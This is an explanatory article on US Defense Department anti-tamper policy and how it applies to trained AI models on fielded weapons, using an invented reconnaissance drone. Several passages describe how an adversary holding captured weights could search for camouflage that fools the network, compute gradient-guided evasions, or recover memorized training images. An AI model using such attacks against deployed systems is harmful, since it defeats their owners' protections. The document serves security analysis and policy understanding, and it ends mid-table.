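# US Military Anti-Tamper Protection and the AI Models Carried on Fielded Weapons

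## What anti-tamper protects, and what an AI-enabled weapon carries

Anti-tamper (AT) is the part of weapons engineering that tries to keep a system's secrets from an adversary who already has the system. Armed forces lose equipment in combat and in accidents, governments sell it abroad, and spies steal it. Someone with a good laboratory may then be able to examine it at length, undisturbed. The protective measures are therefore built into the weapon's own chips, software and casing, and they have to work without help from the owner's side. Some weapons now carry trained AI models, which are expensive to produce but awkward to protect because they are ordinary computer files that are very easy to copy.

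The US Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), or Directive 5200.47E, defines anti-tamper as systems engineering meant to "prevent or delay exploitation" of critical program information, roughly the elements that give US forces their technical advantage. The definition covers both domestic and export versions of a system. Exploitation here mostly means reverse engineering, or working out a system's design from the finished product.

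The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote in *Defense Acquisitions* (2004) that anti-tamper techniques are meant to slow or discourage exploitation but will not prevent it. Delay can still be enough, because secrets lose value over time. Huber and Scott (1999), in *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition*, gave the example of a custom processor that commercial chips will match within three to five years. Heavy protection for it makes little sense, since its advantage will soon be gone. Stronger encryption of a weapon's software, however, might hold out for as long as the weapon stays in service, and a delay that long is as good as prevention.

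Weapons program officials have sometimes treated anti-tamper and cybersecurity as the same thing. In GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), officials in one program office said that anti-tamper and information assurance (the protection of information and information systems) were interchangeable. They thought that meeting the National Security Agency's hundreds of information assurance requirements should be enough. GAO responded that some measures overlap, but that meeting one set of requirements does not guarantee meeting the other. Anti-tamper assumes that the attacker has the machine, along with tools and plenty of time to work on it, whereas much of ordinary computer security assumes that the defender still has it.

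### Countermeasures, copies and alterations

The directive lists three harms: countermeasure development, unintended technology transfer, and alteration of the system.

Huber and Scott opened their article with an invented story about countermeasures. An uncrewed combat aircraft goes down, probably from engine failure, and overhead imagery shows an advanced air-to-air missile lying beside the wreck, apparently undamaged. The missile beats the enemy's electronic jamming only because of special algorithms in its processor. If the enemy can download that software, he can learn how the missile works and update his jammers without building a missile of his own, which would endanger the air superiority of the past few days.

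Technology transfer is the older worry. American designers introduced the AIM-9 air-to-air missile in the 1950s, and it performed better than they had expected. Huber and Scott recount that the Soviet Union got hold of the technology and quickly produced a clone, which NATO called the AA-2 Atoll. They also give an example from 1915, when Anthony Fokker's mechanism for firing a machine gun through a spinning propeller gave German pilots control of the air. That lasted until one of the pilots got lost in bad weather and came down behind French lines.

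The directive gives no example of alteration, but a foreign buyer might unlock a radar mode that the United States had left out of the export version, or someone who captured a drone might rewrite its software in order to use it. Either would first have to understand the system, which is why the definition ties alteration to reverse engineering.

The best-known public case of the kind of loss anti-tamper addresses is the RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone that came down in Iran in 2011 while on a CIA mission. President Obama asked Iran to return it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Iran to return spy drone* (2011). By the following April, Iran claimed to have extracted the drone's data and begun building a copy, and the Pentagon would not comment on the claim, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran says it has taken data from U.S. drone* (2012).

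In a similar case in 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard recovered a Dive-LD, a 19-foot underwater drone that Anduril makes for the US Navy, after it malfunctioned near the Strait of Hormuz. The Navy called it an older, defective model with no classified sonar or radar aboard. In Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*, which relays a Reuters report, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute says that Iranian engineers could definitely work out the mechanical systems. He is more doubtful that they could get into the software, which reportedly has its own defenses. Clark is guessing, but the distinction matters for AI because a trained model is part of the software.

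### Deter, impede, detect, respond

The Department of Defense's anti-tamper website divides the work into four aims and gives each a one-line definition.

Deterrence means discouraging an adversary from trying to tamper with a weapon. Huber and Scott described a US policy of acknowledging that American weapons contain anti-tamper measures without giving details about them. An adversary who has captured only one weapon then has to consider that opening it may ruin it.

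Impeding means slowing down an attempt that goes ahead anyway. The standard example is a thin opaque coating over a chip, which makes it very hard to reach the circuitry without destroying it.

Detection means registering that someone is tampering. One of the simplest detectors is a switch under the lid of an electronics box, which trips when someone lifts the lid.

To respond is to take an action or impose a penalty once the switch has tripped. For example, the box might erase the key needed to read its stored software.

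Detecting tampering protects a drone in a foreign laboratory only if it triggers an automatic response, because nobody on the owner's side is there to act on an alarm. A violent response can complicate repairs, however. Huber and Scott pointed out that a depot will have difficulty removing a cover if moving it sets off an explosive. Designers also combine protections so that an attacker who gets through one meets another. GAO's 2004 report describes a program that encrypts the critical data on a chip and also coats the chip.

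### Origins, and how much of the policy is public

The policy began in February 1999, when the Pentagon's acquisition chief sent a memorandum telling the military services to use anti-tamper techniques. A 2001 memorandum put the Air Force in charge of carrying out the policy. The 2015 directive cancelled both memoranda and made the policy a formal departmentwide rule.

An executive order of September 2025 authorized "Department of War" as a secondary title for the Department of Defense, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the new name still had no basis in statute, although the House had passed a bill in July to give it one. The anti-tamper directive, last amended in December 2020, uses "Department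 of Defense".

Detailed anti-tamper requirements are not public because many techniques are what Huber and Scott call "fragile", meaning that an attacker who knows which one protects a given part is already partway to defeating it. GAO noted in 2004 that program managers record their anti-tamper decisions in a classified annex. For its 2008 review, GAO interviewed officials from 14 program offices but could not name any of the programs. The department was then drafting standard anti-tamper guidelines, which were also classified.

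Outsiders can read the policy, a handful of generic examples repeated across documents (encryption, coatings, self-destructing parts), public standards for secure hardware, and published research on attacking chips and models. They can work out from these what is feasible, but nobody without a clearance can check whether any particular American drone does it. Neither the directive nor its companion instruction, the Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), uses the words "artificial intelligence", though the instruction gives software algorithms as an example of what may need protecting.

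### How a trained model gets onto a weapon

A trained model is a program whose behavior comes mostly from numbers set during training, and only in small part from instructions that a person wrote. In a hypothetical reconnaissance drone that finds and reports military vehicles on the ground, the target-recognition network contains 50 million of these numbers.

The model's weights are learned from training data, in this case aerial images in which people have drawn a box around each vehicle and labeled its type. Collecting these images is often the hard part, because someone has to photograph a foreign army's vehicles from the right angles, with the right type of camera, in snow, in dust and under netting.

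Training takes place on large computers at home. The network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. They start out random, so the first answers are nonsense. A training program runs a batch of images through the network, compares the answers with the human labels, and boils the mismatch down to one error figure, L. It then works out by calculus how L would change if each weight w moved a little, and shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the error:

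new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. After many repetitions, the weights settle at values that give mostly right answers, including, if the training went well, on images not used in training. The arrangement of the chain, called the architecture, often comes from a published design that anyone can download, but the weights do not. They contain nearly everything gained from the collecting, labeling and computing.

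Engineers usually shrink the model before loading it onto the drone. Training commonly uses 16 or 32 bits for each weight w. For the drone, they round each weight to 8 bits, storing it as a whole number q between −128 and 127, with a scale factor s that many weights share, so that w ≈ s × q. This makes the network considerably faster but slightly less accurate. Fifty million weights then take up 50 megabytes, about as much as a dozen phone photographs, instead of the 200 megabytes they would need at 32 bits.

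The weights are a file of numbers and need software and hardware to process an image. Runtime software copies them from storage into working memory and runs each camera frame through the network's calculations in the right order. An accelerator does the arithmetic. This is a chip or part of a chip, such as a graphics processor, that does huge numbers of multiplications at the same time. A network of this size may need tens of billions of multiplications for every frame. Running a trained model on new input is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights.

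The drone has to do its inference on board, because if it relied on a radio link, it would stop recognizing anything as soon as the enemy jammed the link. A company that sells a chatbot can keep the weights in a guarded data center and send customers only answers, but the drone has to carry its weights with it. While it is looking for targets, the weights must be in memory in a form the accelerator can use.

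### What the drone carries

The invented drone runs its network on a commercial embedded computer, a small board of the kind that manufacturers sell for robots and security cameras. This keeps the price down. It also means that an adversary can buy the same board, read the manuals and practice on a few spares before touching the captured one. On that computer and its storage are:

- the weights, 50 MB of them;
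- the preprocessing code, which resizes each frame and adjusts its brightness to match the training images (without it the weights give poor answers, so anyone copying the network will want it too);
- the decision thresholds, such as a rule that the drone reports a vehicle only when the network's score passes 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1;
- the mission data: route, maps, radio settings, the types of vehicle to look for that day;
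- the imagery that the drone has recorded since takeoff.

The weapon normally doesn't carry the training set, the training program or the test results. Inference needs none of them, and a large collection of labeled images would waste storage. Recorded imagery is a partial exception because it is raw material for the next training set, and a drone that comes down at the end of a long flight may have hours of it aboard.

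Countermeasures look like the worst of the directive's three harms for this drone. An adversary's engineers who have the weights, the preprocessing code and the thresholds can run the network on their own computers, against pictures of their own trucks, as often as they like. They can try one paint scheme after another until the score drops below 0.8. They can also hold the weights fixed and use the calculus from training to work out which changes to the picture would lower the score fastest.

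Copying is easier than it was with the AIM-9 because nothing has to be manufactured, and the stolen file will run on another commercial board of the same model. But an army has limited use for a network that recognizes its own vehicles, except as a starting point for training a different network or as something to trade to a third country. Anyone who can write to the drone's storage as well as read it could also alter the model, by loading weights trained to pick out American vehicles, and then relaunch the drone.

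## When a trained model or its data counts as critical program information

Anti-tamper applies only to critical program information (CPI). Before anyone designs protection for the drone, its program office (the team that runs its development and purchase) has to decide whether the weights or anything else aboard is CPI. If nothing is, the drone gets no anti-tamper, no matter how damaging its loss would be.

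### The definition and its predecessor

Department of Defense Instruction 5200.39, issued in May 2015, defines CPI as "U.S. capability elements" that contribute to the technical advantage of American forces and whose compromise would undermine US military preeminence. It gives as examples software algorithms and specific hardware, whether on the system itself, its training equipment or its maintenance support equipment. Training equipment here means simulators and other gear for training people, not the computers that train neural networks. The latest amendment, in October 2020, only updated an official's title. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) still cites that edition.

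The previous edition (Department of Defense, 2008) defined CPI more broadly, as any element or component of a program whose compromise could seriously degrade the mission, shorten the system's useful life in combat, reduce the US technological advantage, significantly change the program's direction, or let an adversary "defeat, counter, copy, or reverse engineer" the technology. The definition also included information about processes and capabilities, so a document could be CPI.

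The drone's labeled training images would easily have qualified as critical program information (CPI) in 2008, because an adversary who stole them could use them to copy the network. Under the current wording, someone has to argue that losing them would undermine American military preeminence, which is a hard case to make for pictures of trucks. The same stricter test applies to the weights, so a network can be useful, expensive and worth stealing without being CPI.

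Offices in the department do not all use the current definition of CPI. Woods (2023), in *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update*, counted over 100 directives, instructions and other issuances that use the term. Some cite older definitions, some cite the current one, and some use wording that traces to neither. Two offices following different issuances could therefore disagree about whether the same model weights are CPI.

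Randy Woods was then the director for systems security engineering and anti-tamper in the Pentagon's research and engineering office. His conference slides are good evidence of how officials think about CPI, but they mix existing guidance with proposals and are not binding. He wanted Instruction 5200.39 to contain one central definition of CPI, with the other policies aligned to it. He also thought the phrase "may include, but are not limited to", which introduces the examples, might be adding to the confusion, although his own preliminary definition kept it.

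### Identifying CPI step by step

To identify critical program information (CPI), program offices start with capability thresholds, according to *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Defense Department's weapons buyers. A threshold is a boundary on a capability or level of performance in an area where the United States has a significant lead. A system that exceeds it may contain CPI.

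Many of the sources programs consult for thresholds are restricted, so these numbers are invented. Suppose the threshold is finding 90 percent of vehicles under camouflage nets from 5 kilometers away. If the best commercial networks find 70 percent and the drone's network finds 75, there is probably nothing to protect. If the drone finds 95 percent, the office has to work out where the extra performance comes from.

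The staff also search the Acquisition Security Database, which is on a classified network and records the CPI that each program has listed. If a missile program has already listed a similar model, that is a reason for the drone program to list its own.

The office then breaks the system down to the lowest level it can, because an engineer can't encrypt a capability such as finding vehicles under nets. The drone's vision system consists of a camera, a computer and recognition software, which includes an architecture, runtime software, preprocessing code and weights. Early in a program, none of these may exist yet, and the office has only performance requirements to work from. Once they exist, engineers could replace them one at a time to find which provides the advantage. If the drone still finds 95 percent of the vehicles with different runtime software, but only 70 percent with publicly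 available weights, the advantage lies in the weights.

Under a further test that DAU suggests, a method or technique may be CPI if it is unique to the US government or industry, if no alternative can achieve the same thing, and if the system's performance depends on it. A model's weights may not meet the second condition. A different network, trained on other images, might find the vehicles just as well, even though nobody else has the same 50 million weights. The adversary is in a good position to train such a network because it owns the vehicles.

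This makes the test a better guide to technology transfer than to countermeasures. An adversary who wants to hide his trucks from the drone gains little from training an equally good network of his own, because he needs to exploit the particular mistakes that the drone's network makes.

The office also separates organic from inherited CPI. Organic CPI is what the program owns and generated. The drone's network is inherited CPI if it came from another program, such as a ground station, that had already listed it as CPI. DAU then has the drone program reassess how likely an adversary is to obtain the system and how serious its loss would be, since a network that was kept in a guarded building may now fly over enemy forces.

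The program manager and the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a program may go on to its next phase, both approve the resulting list, which goes into the Program Protection Plan. DAU notes that not every program has CPI, so the list may be empty. How strongly to protect each item is a separate decision.

A model's CPI status can change over time. Woods cited department guidance for programs to reassess CPI before each milestone and technical review, throughout operations, and specifically when software or hardware changes. Retraining can change a network's status even if its code stays the same. For example, retraining on a thousand new images might take the drone from 75 to 95 percent, making the new weights candidates for CPI when the old ones were not.

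It is harder to handle a model that stops being critical. Commercial networks may catch up within a year or two, and the drone's weights would then give little advantage. But Woods pointed out that Instruction 5200.39 makes nobody responsible for removing a CPI designation, so the weights could stay on the list even then.

### What falls outside the definition

DAU's guide names several things that are not CPI:

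- personal, health, financial and logistics information;
- operational information, such as waypoints and target locations;
- vulnerabilities and weaknesses;
- unmodified commercial off-the-shelf products;
- cryptographic solutions, and the systems that handle or connect several levels of classified information.

Woods gave nearly the same list and added designs, system performance and manufacturing details. On another slide, he said that user and sensor data are not CPI. He also said that a component, such as a thermal camera that takes 30 frames a second, can face export restrictions without being CPI.

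Target locations could get people killed if they leaked, and Woods noted that user and sensor data may be classified. This information still falls outside CPI because it is not part of what makes American equipment technically better, and other rules cover it.

Because CPI excludes vulnerabilities, a list of paint patterns that fool the drone's network is not CPI, even though it would be about the most useful thing an enemy could find. The network's weights, from which an enemy could work out those patterns, might be CPI. The department still protects the list by requiring, in Instruction 5200.39, a classification review of any vulnerabilities that a Program Protection Plan contains.

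### Only what is on the end item

Anti-tamper covers only the CPI on the end item, the finished system that goes into the field or abroad. Woods called this "resident" CPI and gave the example of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers configure after it leaves the factory. An engineer prepares the configuration on a computer, and a device called a programmer loads it onto the chip. CPI may be present on the computer, the programmer and the chip, but only the CPI on the chip is considered for anti-tamper. Guards, personnel checks and network security protect the rest.

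The drone's weights follow the same route, from a training server to a laptop that loads them onto the drone, and then to the drone's storage. The file is identical at each stop, so if the weights are CPI, they are CPI on the server too. Only the drone's copy is a candidate for anti-tamper.

The laptop is hard to classify. Enemy troops could capture it along with the drones at a forward base, and the definition of CPI expressly mentions maintenance support equipment. But the laptop corresponds to the programmer in Woods's illustration, which falls outside the resident rule. A careful program office might treat a laptop that travels with the unit as an end item in its own right, though Woods's slides don't require this.

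The resident rule also means that anti-tamper doesn't apply to the labeled training images, even if they are CPI, because they stay on the developer's servers. It is unclear whether they are CPI. Woods states that sensor data is not CPI, but does so under a heading about systems in operation, so the statement doesn't clearly cover data that people have sorted and labeled for development. A very rare set, such as radar recordings of a new foreign missile, might meet the definition. The department would then have to protect it with security measures for buildings, people and networks.

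It is also unclear whether the training recipe, meaning the settings and techniques that produced good weights, counts as critical program information. DAU's test covers production processes, but Woods's list of exclusions includes manufacturing details, with a note that an update will include processes. Neither source mentions training. The recipe is not normally carried on the fielded weapon.

### The example drone, part by part

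No public document applies these rules to a neural network, so the table separates answers based on a written exclusion from those inferred from the rules' wording.

| What the drone carries | Likely status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial embedded computer | Not CPI | Written exclusion: unmodified commercial product |
| Published architecture and off-the-shelf runtime software | Not CPI | Written exclusion if unmodified; anyone can obtain them |
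| Weights from the program's own training | Possibly CPI | Inference: depends on whether they take the drone past a capability threshold |
| Preprocessing code | Probably not CPI | Inference: resizing and brightness correction are ordinary techniques |
| Decision threshold of 0.8 | Probably not CPI by itself | Inference: one number gives little technical advantage |
| Route, target types and other mission data | Mostly not CPI | Written exclusion for waypoints and target locations; inference for the rest |
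| Imagery recorded in flight | Not CPI | Woods's guidance on sensor data |

The recorded imagery could be what an intelligence officer worries about most, since it shows what the Americans were looking at and how well they could see it. It still gets no anti-tamper protection of its own, but designers can encrypt the whole storage drive, which protects the imagery along with everything else on it.

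### Whether weights are "software algorithms"

The definition mentions software algorithms, but a file of 50 million numbers doesn't look much like one. The glossary of the Department of Defense's AI guide defines an algorithm as a method or set of rules to follow in calculations. By that definition, the drone's algorithm is its published architecture, and the weights are only numbers used in it. The guide also describes an AI model as "an algorithm and data set", and if the weights are the data set, they look more like the data that Woods excludes from CPI.

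Congress seems to draw a similar line. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the yearly defense authorization act, lists "numerical parameters (including model weights)" separately from methods and algorithms.

The argument for protecting the weights is that a network can't recognize anything without them. If engineers wrote a signal filter by hand for a missile, they would protect its constants along with its formula, and a network's weights are also constants, though far more numerous.

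The texts that separate weights from algorithms are also weaker evidence than they look. Section 1513 refers to algorithms "used to develop" an AI system, which are training methods, so the statute gives little guidance on how to describe the finished network. The AI guide lists a model's data and weights separately when it discusses disposal, so the "data set" in its description of a model is probably the training data.

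The case for including weights is stronger, mainly because they don't have to be algorithms to qualify. The definition's list of examples isn't exhaustive, and weights can be another kind of capability element. The AI guide also tells programs to get an intelligence community assessment of whether an AI system gives American forces a technical advantage. If it does, protection should follow Instruction 5200.39 and the anti-tamper directive. The department evidently expects some AI systems to contain CPI. In a system that combines a commercial computer with a published architecture, the weights are the obvious candidate.

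The label could still cause trouble later. Once an office has found CPI on the end item, Woods has the office ask whether the item contains software algorithms or microelectronics that would benefit from anti-tamper. An official who reads "algorithms" narrowly might answer no for a file of weights. That would be a poor reading, since erasing or encrypting such a file works as well as it does for any other software.

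### Harder cases

These answers are inferences as well, and an official with access to the restricted guidelines might answer differently.

**An unmodified open-weight model.** Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. If the program office loads one onto the drone unchanged, the exclusion for unmodified commercial products should apply. Even if a free download does not count as a commercial product, the model would fail the main test for critical program information, because an adversary can download it too.

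Rounding the model's weights to 8 bits changes nearly every number in the file, so a literal reader could call the model modified and say the exclusion for unmodified models no longer applies. Even then, the rounded weights would count as CPI only if they gave a technical advantage, and rounding doesn't create one.

If an adversary learned which public model the drone uses, he could search for paint schemes that fool it, and he wouldn't need to capture a drone to do so. The office would have to classify the model's identity because knowing it exposes a weakness.

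**The same model, fine-tuned on classified imagery.** Fine-tuning means continuing the training of an existing model on new data. The program starts from the public weights B and ends up with

W = B + D

where D holds the changes. The result is no longer an unmodified product. If it takes the drone past a capability threshold, W is a strong candidate for CPI.

However, all of the advantage is in D. Some fine-tuning methods store D as a small separate file, and an office that breaks the system down to its lowest level would list only that file. If the engineers have merged everything into W, they have to protect all of W, because anyone who has it can download B and subtract it to recover D.

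Training on the classified imagery does not by itself make a model's weights CPI, because Instruction 5200.39 has officials identify CPI first and then assess it for classification as a separate decision. Weights that reveal something about secret images could be classified without giving any advantage that counts as CPI, and a model trained entirely on unclassified images could have weights that are CPI if it performed well enough.

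The drone might carry a table of cutoff scores, such as 0.8 for trucks and 0.6 for missile launchers, instead of a single cutoff of 0.8. If operators fill in the table before each flight, it looks like operational information or user data. If the developers fixed the values after months of testing, the table is closer to being part of the recognition software.

Even then, the table alone is of limited use to an adversary, who also needs the weights to find out what score a vehicle gets. A program that lists the weights could reasonably include the table with them as one item.

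**Training images cached on board.** A drone might carry a few hundred labeled images, perhaps for checking that the network still works after an update. The resident rule doesn't exclude these images, because they are stored on the drone, but they are sensor data, which is not CPI under Woods's guidance. Losing a few hundred images would also rarely undermine military preeminence, though one could argue for counting them as CPI because the labels represent a lot of American work and the definition's list of examples is open. If the images are sensitive, the simplest protection is to keep them off the drone.

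A trained model can memorize parts of its training data, and someone who has the weights can sometimes recover those parts. This doesn't make the weights CPI if the data wasn't CPI. If the training images were secret, it may be a reason to classify the weights, since the file would contain some of those images in another form.

The answer changes if the training data captures a protected technique. Suppose engineers train the drone's network to imitate another weapon's secret signal-processing algorithm from examples of its inputs and outputs. The new weights then hold a working approximation of an algorithm that another program has listed as CPI. Inherited CPI is the closest fit, even though nobody copied any code.

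### Classification and the AI security guide

A model or dataset that is not critical program information may still be classified, which limits who may see it and dictates how they store and move it. These rules bind only people on the owner's side. If an enemy captures a drone carrying the model or data, the only protection left is whatever encryption the designers installed to meet the storage rules.

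Every AI system that the department operates also falls under its general cybersecurity process, which the 2025 guide adapts to AI. The guide offers best practices, while the binding requirements come from the policies it cites. The hardware and software that host a model, called the infrastructure layer, need a formal authorization to operate, but the model needs only a security assessment, whose results go into the host system's file. Weapons follow the same scheme, along with the department's guidance for control systems and its directive on autonomous weapons.

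The guide doesn't discuss an enemy capturing a weapon. It comes closest in its list of threats to deployed systems, which includes reverse engineering, full access to the model, and theft of intellectual property. The department took its threats from ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI that the nonprofit MITRE maintains. The list also has an entry called "Physical Environment Access", which in ATLAS refers to an attacker manipulating what the sensors detect, for example by painting a truck, rather than capturing the system.

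Most of the recommended defenses depend on the owner still having the machine. They include scanning it for weaknesses, watching for unusual activity and controlling who logs in. Encrypting stored data is also recommended, and it still applies after capture. "Tamper Resistance and Detection" is listed among the measures for AI models in the design phase, but not among those for deployed systems.

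The guide also calls for properly destroying a retired system's data, including the weights and test results, so that nothing sensitive leaves the department's control. But a crashed drone leaves that control before anyone can follow the procedure. For protection against an adversary who has the hardware, the guide mainly refers readers to Instruction 5200.39 and the anti-tamper directive, which covers only systems that give a technical advantage.

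### Section 1513 and contractor certification

Section 1513, which became law in December 2025, protects more than the CPI rules do. It requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI systems the department acquires, including their source code, weights and the data used to develop them. Coverage doesn't depend on military preeminence, so the drone's training images are covered even if they clearly don't qualify as CPI. The framework must address tampering, theft and unintended exposure, with security in proportion to the risk.

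The statute doesn't mention battlefield capture, though one could argue that "all relevant aspects of the security" of the department's AI systems must include it, and that a captured model is a stolen one. The requirements that follow from the framework fall on contractors who develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. They can therefore do much more to protect a model in a company's server room than one on a drone the military is flying.

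Congress wanted the strictest tier to resemble the protection of national security systems, a legal category that already includes equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. The drone's computer falls into that category as soon as the department operates it. The tier would mainly bring protection of a contractor's copy of the weights closer to the standard for the drone's copy.

The department does not appear to have published the framework as of early October 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) found no deadline for it in the statute, only a status update to Congress due by June 16, 2026. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won't stop bullets* later noted that the date had passed. The companion provision, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), calls for a departmentwide AI security policy and a report on threats and security measures, due August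 31.

Meanwhile, the department has suspended part of a program that the framework was meant to use. Congress asked the department to build on existing programs as far as feasible, and named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether defense contractors protect sensitive government information on their own computers. In the first phase, which began in November 2025, most contractors assess themselves. The second phase, due to start on November 10, 2026, would have brought in independent assessors for contractors who handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. On July 13 the department suspended this phase, citing the burden on small businesses and companies new to defense work, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026).

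Contractors still have to implement 110 security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, post their self-assessment scores and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. In its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), the Department of War told contracting officers to amend solicitations and contracts to match the suspension.

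None of this repeals section 1513, so the department can still write the framework and put its requirements into contracts some other way. For now, however, the framework no longer has the planned system of outside inspection, so a contractor that keeps the drone's weights on an unclassified network will mostly assess its own security. Protection of the copy on the drone is unaffected, because anti-tamper requirements follow from the identification of CPI and don't depend on contractor certification.

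The certification program may change. The department set up a task force to review it and report within 60 days, according to Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*. Harper (2026) reported on September 9, in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, that officials were still working through industry's responses.

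## How the level of protection is set, planned and checked

Once the program office has listed the drone's weights as CPI, it must decide how strongly to protect them. The Department of Defense's instruction on CPI sets out three factors to consider.

Consequence of compromise is the military advantage the United States would lose and the time and resources it would need to regain it. Exposure is the likelihood that an adversary could obtain the end item, which depends mostly on where the system operates. Threat is an assessment of how interested foreign adversaries are in the information and how skilled they are at getting it. For this purpose, the Defense Intelligence Agency produces country-by-country assessments that rate five risks, including a country's competence in the technology and its ability to absorb what it acquires.

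The rules for turning these three judgments into a protection level are not public, and the public documents differ on what determines the level. The Department of Defense's anti-tamper directive bases protection on consequence and exposure, without mentioning threat. In his 2023 slides, Woods described anti-tamper as assigning "variable protection levels" by consequence alone. Perhaps consequence sets the level, exposure determines whether anti-tamper is the right kind of protection, and designers use threat to work out what sort of attack to expect, but this is a guess.

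### The same model in a drone and in a ground station

Suppose the drone's network also runs on a ground station at an air base in the United States, where it searches recorded imagery after each flight. The drone and the ground station use the same 50-megabyte file.

The consequence of losing the file is therefore nearly the same for both machines. An adversary who gets it from either one can use it to look for paint schemes that hide his trucks. The Americans would have to collect new images and train a network with different weaknesses, which might take eight months. Until then, both the drone and the ground station would miss the repainted trucks.

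The threat is similar too, since the same foreign army wants the file. But that army may be better at reading a crashed drone's memory, which takes an electronics laboratory, than at getting into the air base, which takes a spy or a hacker.

Exposure is very different. Say that one flight in a hundred ends with the drone on the ground where the enemy can recover it. If every flight carries the same independent risk p, the chance that the enemy has at least one drone after n flights is

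P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01, the chance of at least one capture is 63 percent after 100 flights and over 99 percent after 500. The first capture is the one that matters, because every drone carries the same weights. The office should therefore treat capture as nearly certain, even though any particular drone will probably return. If an adversary has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of obtaining the ground station, the chance over ten years is about 1 percent.

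The drone's copy needs anti-tamper protection that will withstand attack in a foreign laboratory for as long as the weights are valuable. The ground station needs guards, personnel checks and network security. A tamper-detecting case would be hard to justify for a computer with armed sentries outside, but the station's security still has to be good because someone with access could copy the file in seconds and leave the original in place.

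Exposure can also change while the equipment stays the same. Woods (2022), in *Critical Program Information Identification*, listed a change of physical location among the events after which a program should reassess its protection. If the Air Force ships the ground station to a base near the front, the old assessment no longer applies.

### "Or equivalent countermeasures" and "when warranted"

The Department of Defense's instruction requires protections to include, at a minimum, anti-tamper, features that make a system safer to export, and several kinds of security, "or equivalent countermeasures". The department's directive, issued about three months later and signed by a more senior official, instead calls for cost-effective protections that include anti-tamper "when warranted".

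Neither wording requires every program with CPI to use anti-tamper, but they differ in who has to justify the decision. Read strictly, the instruction makes anti-tamper part of the default, so an office that leaves it out should be able to name something just as good. Under the directive, someone first has to show that anti-tamper is worth having. The instruction is also ambiguous, because "equivalent countermeasures" could replace the whole list or only its last item.

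The difference in wording hardly matters for the ground station, because guards are an equivalent countermeasure under one document and anti-tamper isn't warranted under the other. It hardly matters for the drone either, because guards and network security don't help after a crash in enemy territory. The wording would matter in a case between these, such as a ground station in a trailer that follows a brigade. A program manager who is short of money would prefer to argue from the directive.

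The department once considered firmer language. Its December 2007 reply to GAO described a proposed rule requiring programs to use appropriate anti-tamper for critical technology unless the milestone decision authority waived it in writing. A written waiver would at least record who decided to go without anti-tamper. The Department of the Air Force's *Technology and Program Protection to Maintain Technological Advantage* (2022) partly serves the same purpose by telling programs to coordinate with the Air Force's anti-tamper office even when they don't need anti-tamper.

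One program in GAO's 2004 review needed to protect miniaturized internal parts with a technique that was still in development and had been delayed from 2002 to 2006. The Defense Department let the program rely instead on American personnel, who would keep the unit in a locked room when it was in foreign countries. Defense officials acknowledged that this can be less reliable than anti-tamper protection.

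### The anti-tamper plan, from concept to final

The office records its choices in an AT plan, which is an appendix to the Program Protection Plan. By the Department of Defense's definition, a mature plan covers:

- the CPI, how critical each item is and what level of protection it needs;
- the general anti-tamper concept;
- the chosen protections and how engineers will build them in;
- a plan for evaluating the result;
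- a plan for managing the cryptographic keys.

Large programs pass three milestones. A program may start maturing its technology at Milestone A, start full engineering development at Milestone B, and start production at Milestone C. Design reviews take place between the milestones. The preliminary design review examines the high-level design, and the critical design review examines the detailed design before anyone builds it.

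In Woods's 2022 chart, the concept version of the plan is due 105 days before Milestone A. The chart then lists, in order, an initial plan, a final plan, a draft evaluation plan, a final evaluation plan and an evaluation report. The Department of the Air Force has its programs submit their AT plans for review before each of the three milestones.

The recognition model probably doesn't exist yet when the drone's office writes its concept plan. The plan can still state that the drone will carry a model worth protecting, that it will fly over enemy territory, and that nobody should be able to read the model after a crash. This is enough to influence the choice of embedded computer, which is hard to undo later. Only some commercial boards can keep a secret key inside the main chip, so an office that buys the cheapest board before considering protection may have nowhere safe to put the key.

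The initial plan can then name specific measures, such as encrypted weights, a key inside the processor and a sensor on the case. Engineers need to know these early because each one takes up space, power and money. The final plan specifies particular parts, wiring and code. It would be most useful around the critical design review, because changing a circuit board after that means paying for it again.

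Retraining complicates this schedule, because developers may keep retraining the network until shortly before delivery, and often afterwards. This is usually harmless, because the plan protects a file in a certain place and new weights of the same size can replace the old ones there. But a larger network might need a second accelerator, or a removable memory card to hold it, and then the plan has to change. The problem is worse if the weights become CPI only late in development, because training on a new batch of images has improved the drone enough to cross a capability threshold. The office would then be starting its concept plan with the hardware already designed.

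Some programs don't go through Milestones A, B and C, because the Defense Department has faster routes for urgent needs and for software. The Department of the Air Force has programs submit their protection plans at the decision points of whichever route they follow. The anti-tamper directive expressly covers urgent operational needs programs.

Planning continues after the drone enters service. In the Air Force, the lead engineer reviews the protection plan at every decision point or at least once a year, and programs must report tampering with fielded systems. Woods's reasons to reassess also include a change in adversaries' skill or interest, a known compromise, and obsolete protections.

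### Who does what

The directive makes the Secretary of the Air Force the department's Executive Agent for anti-tamper. The Air Force therefore writes the guidance for all the services, but each service and agency still has to protect its own weapons.

| Who | Role |
|---|---|
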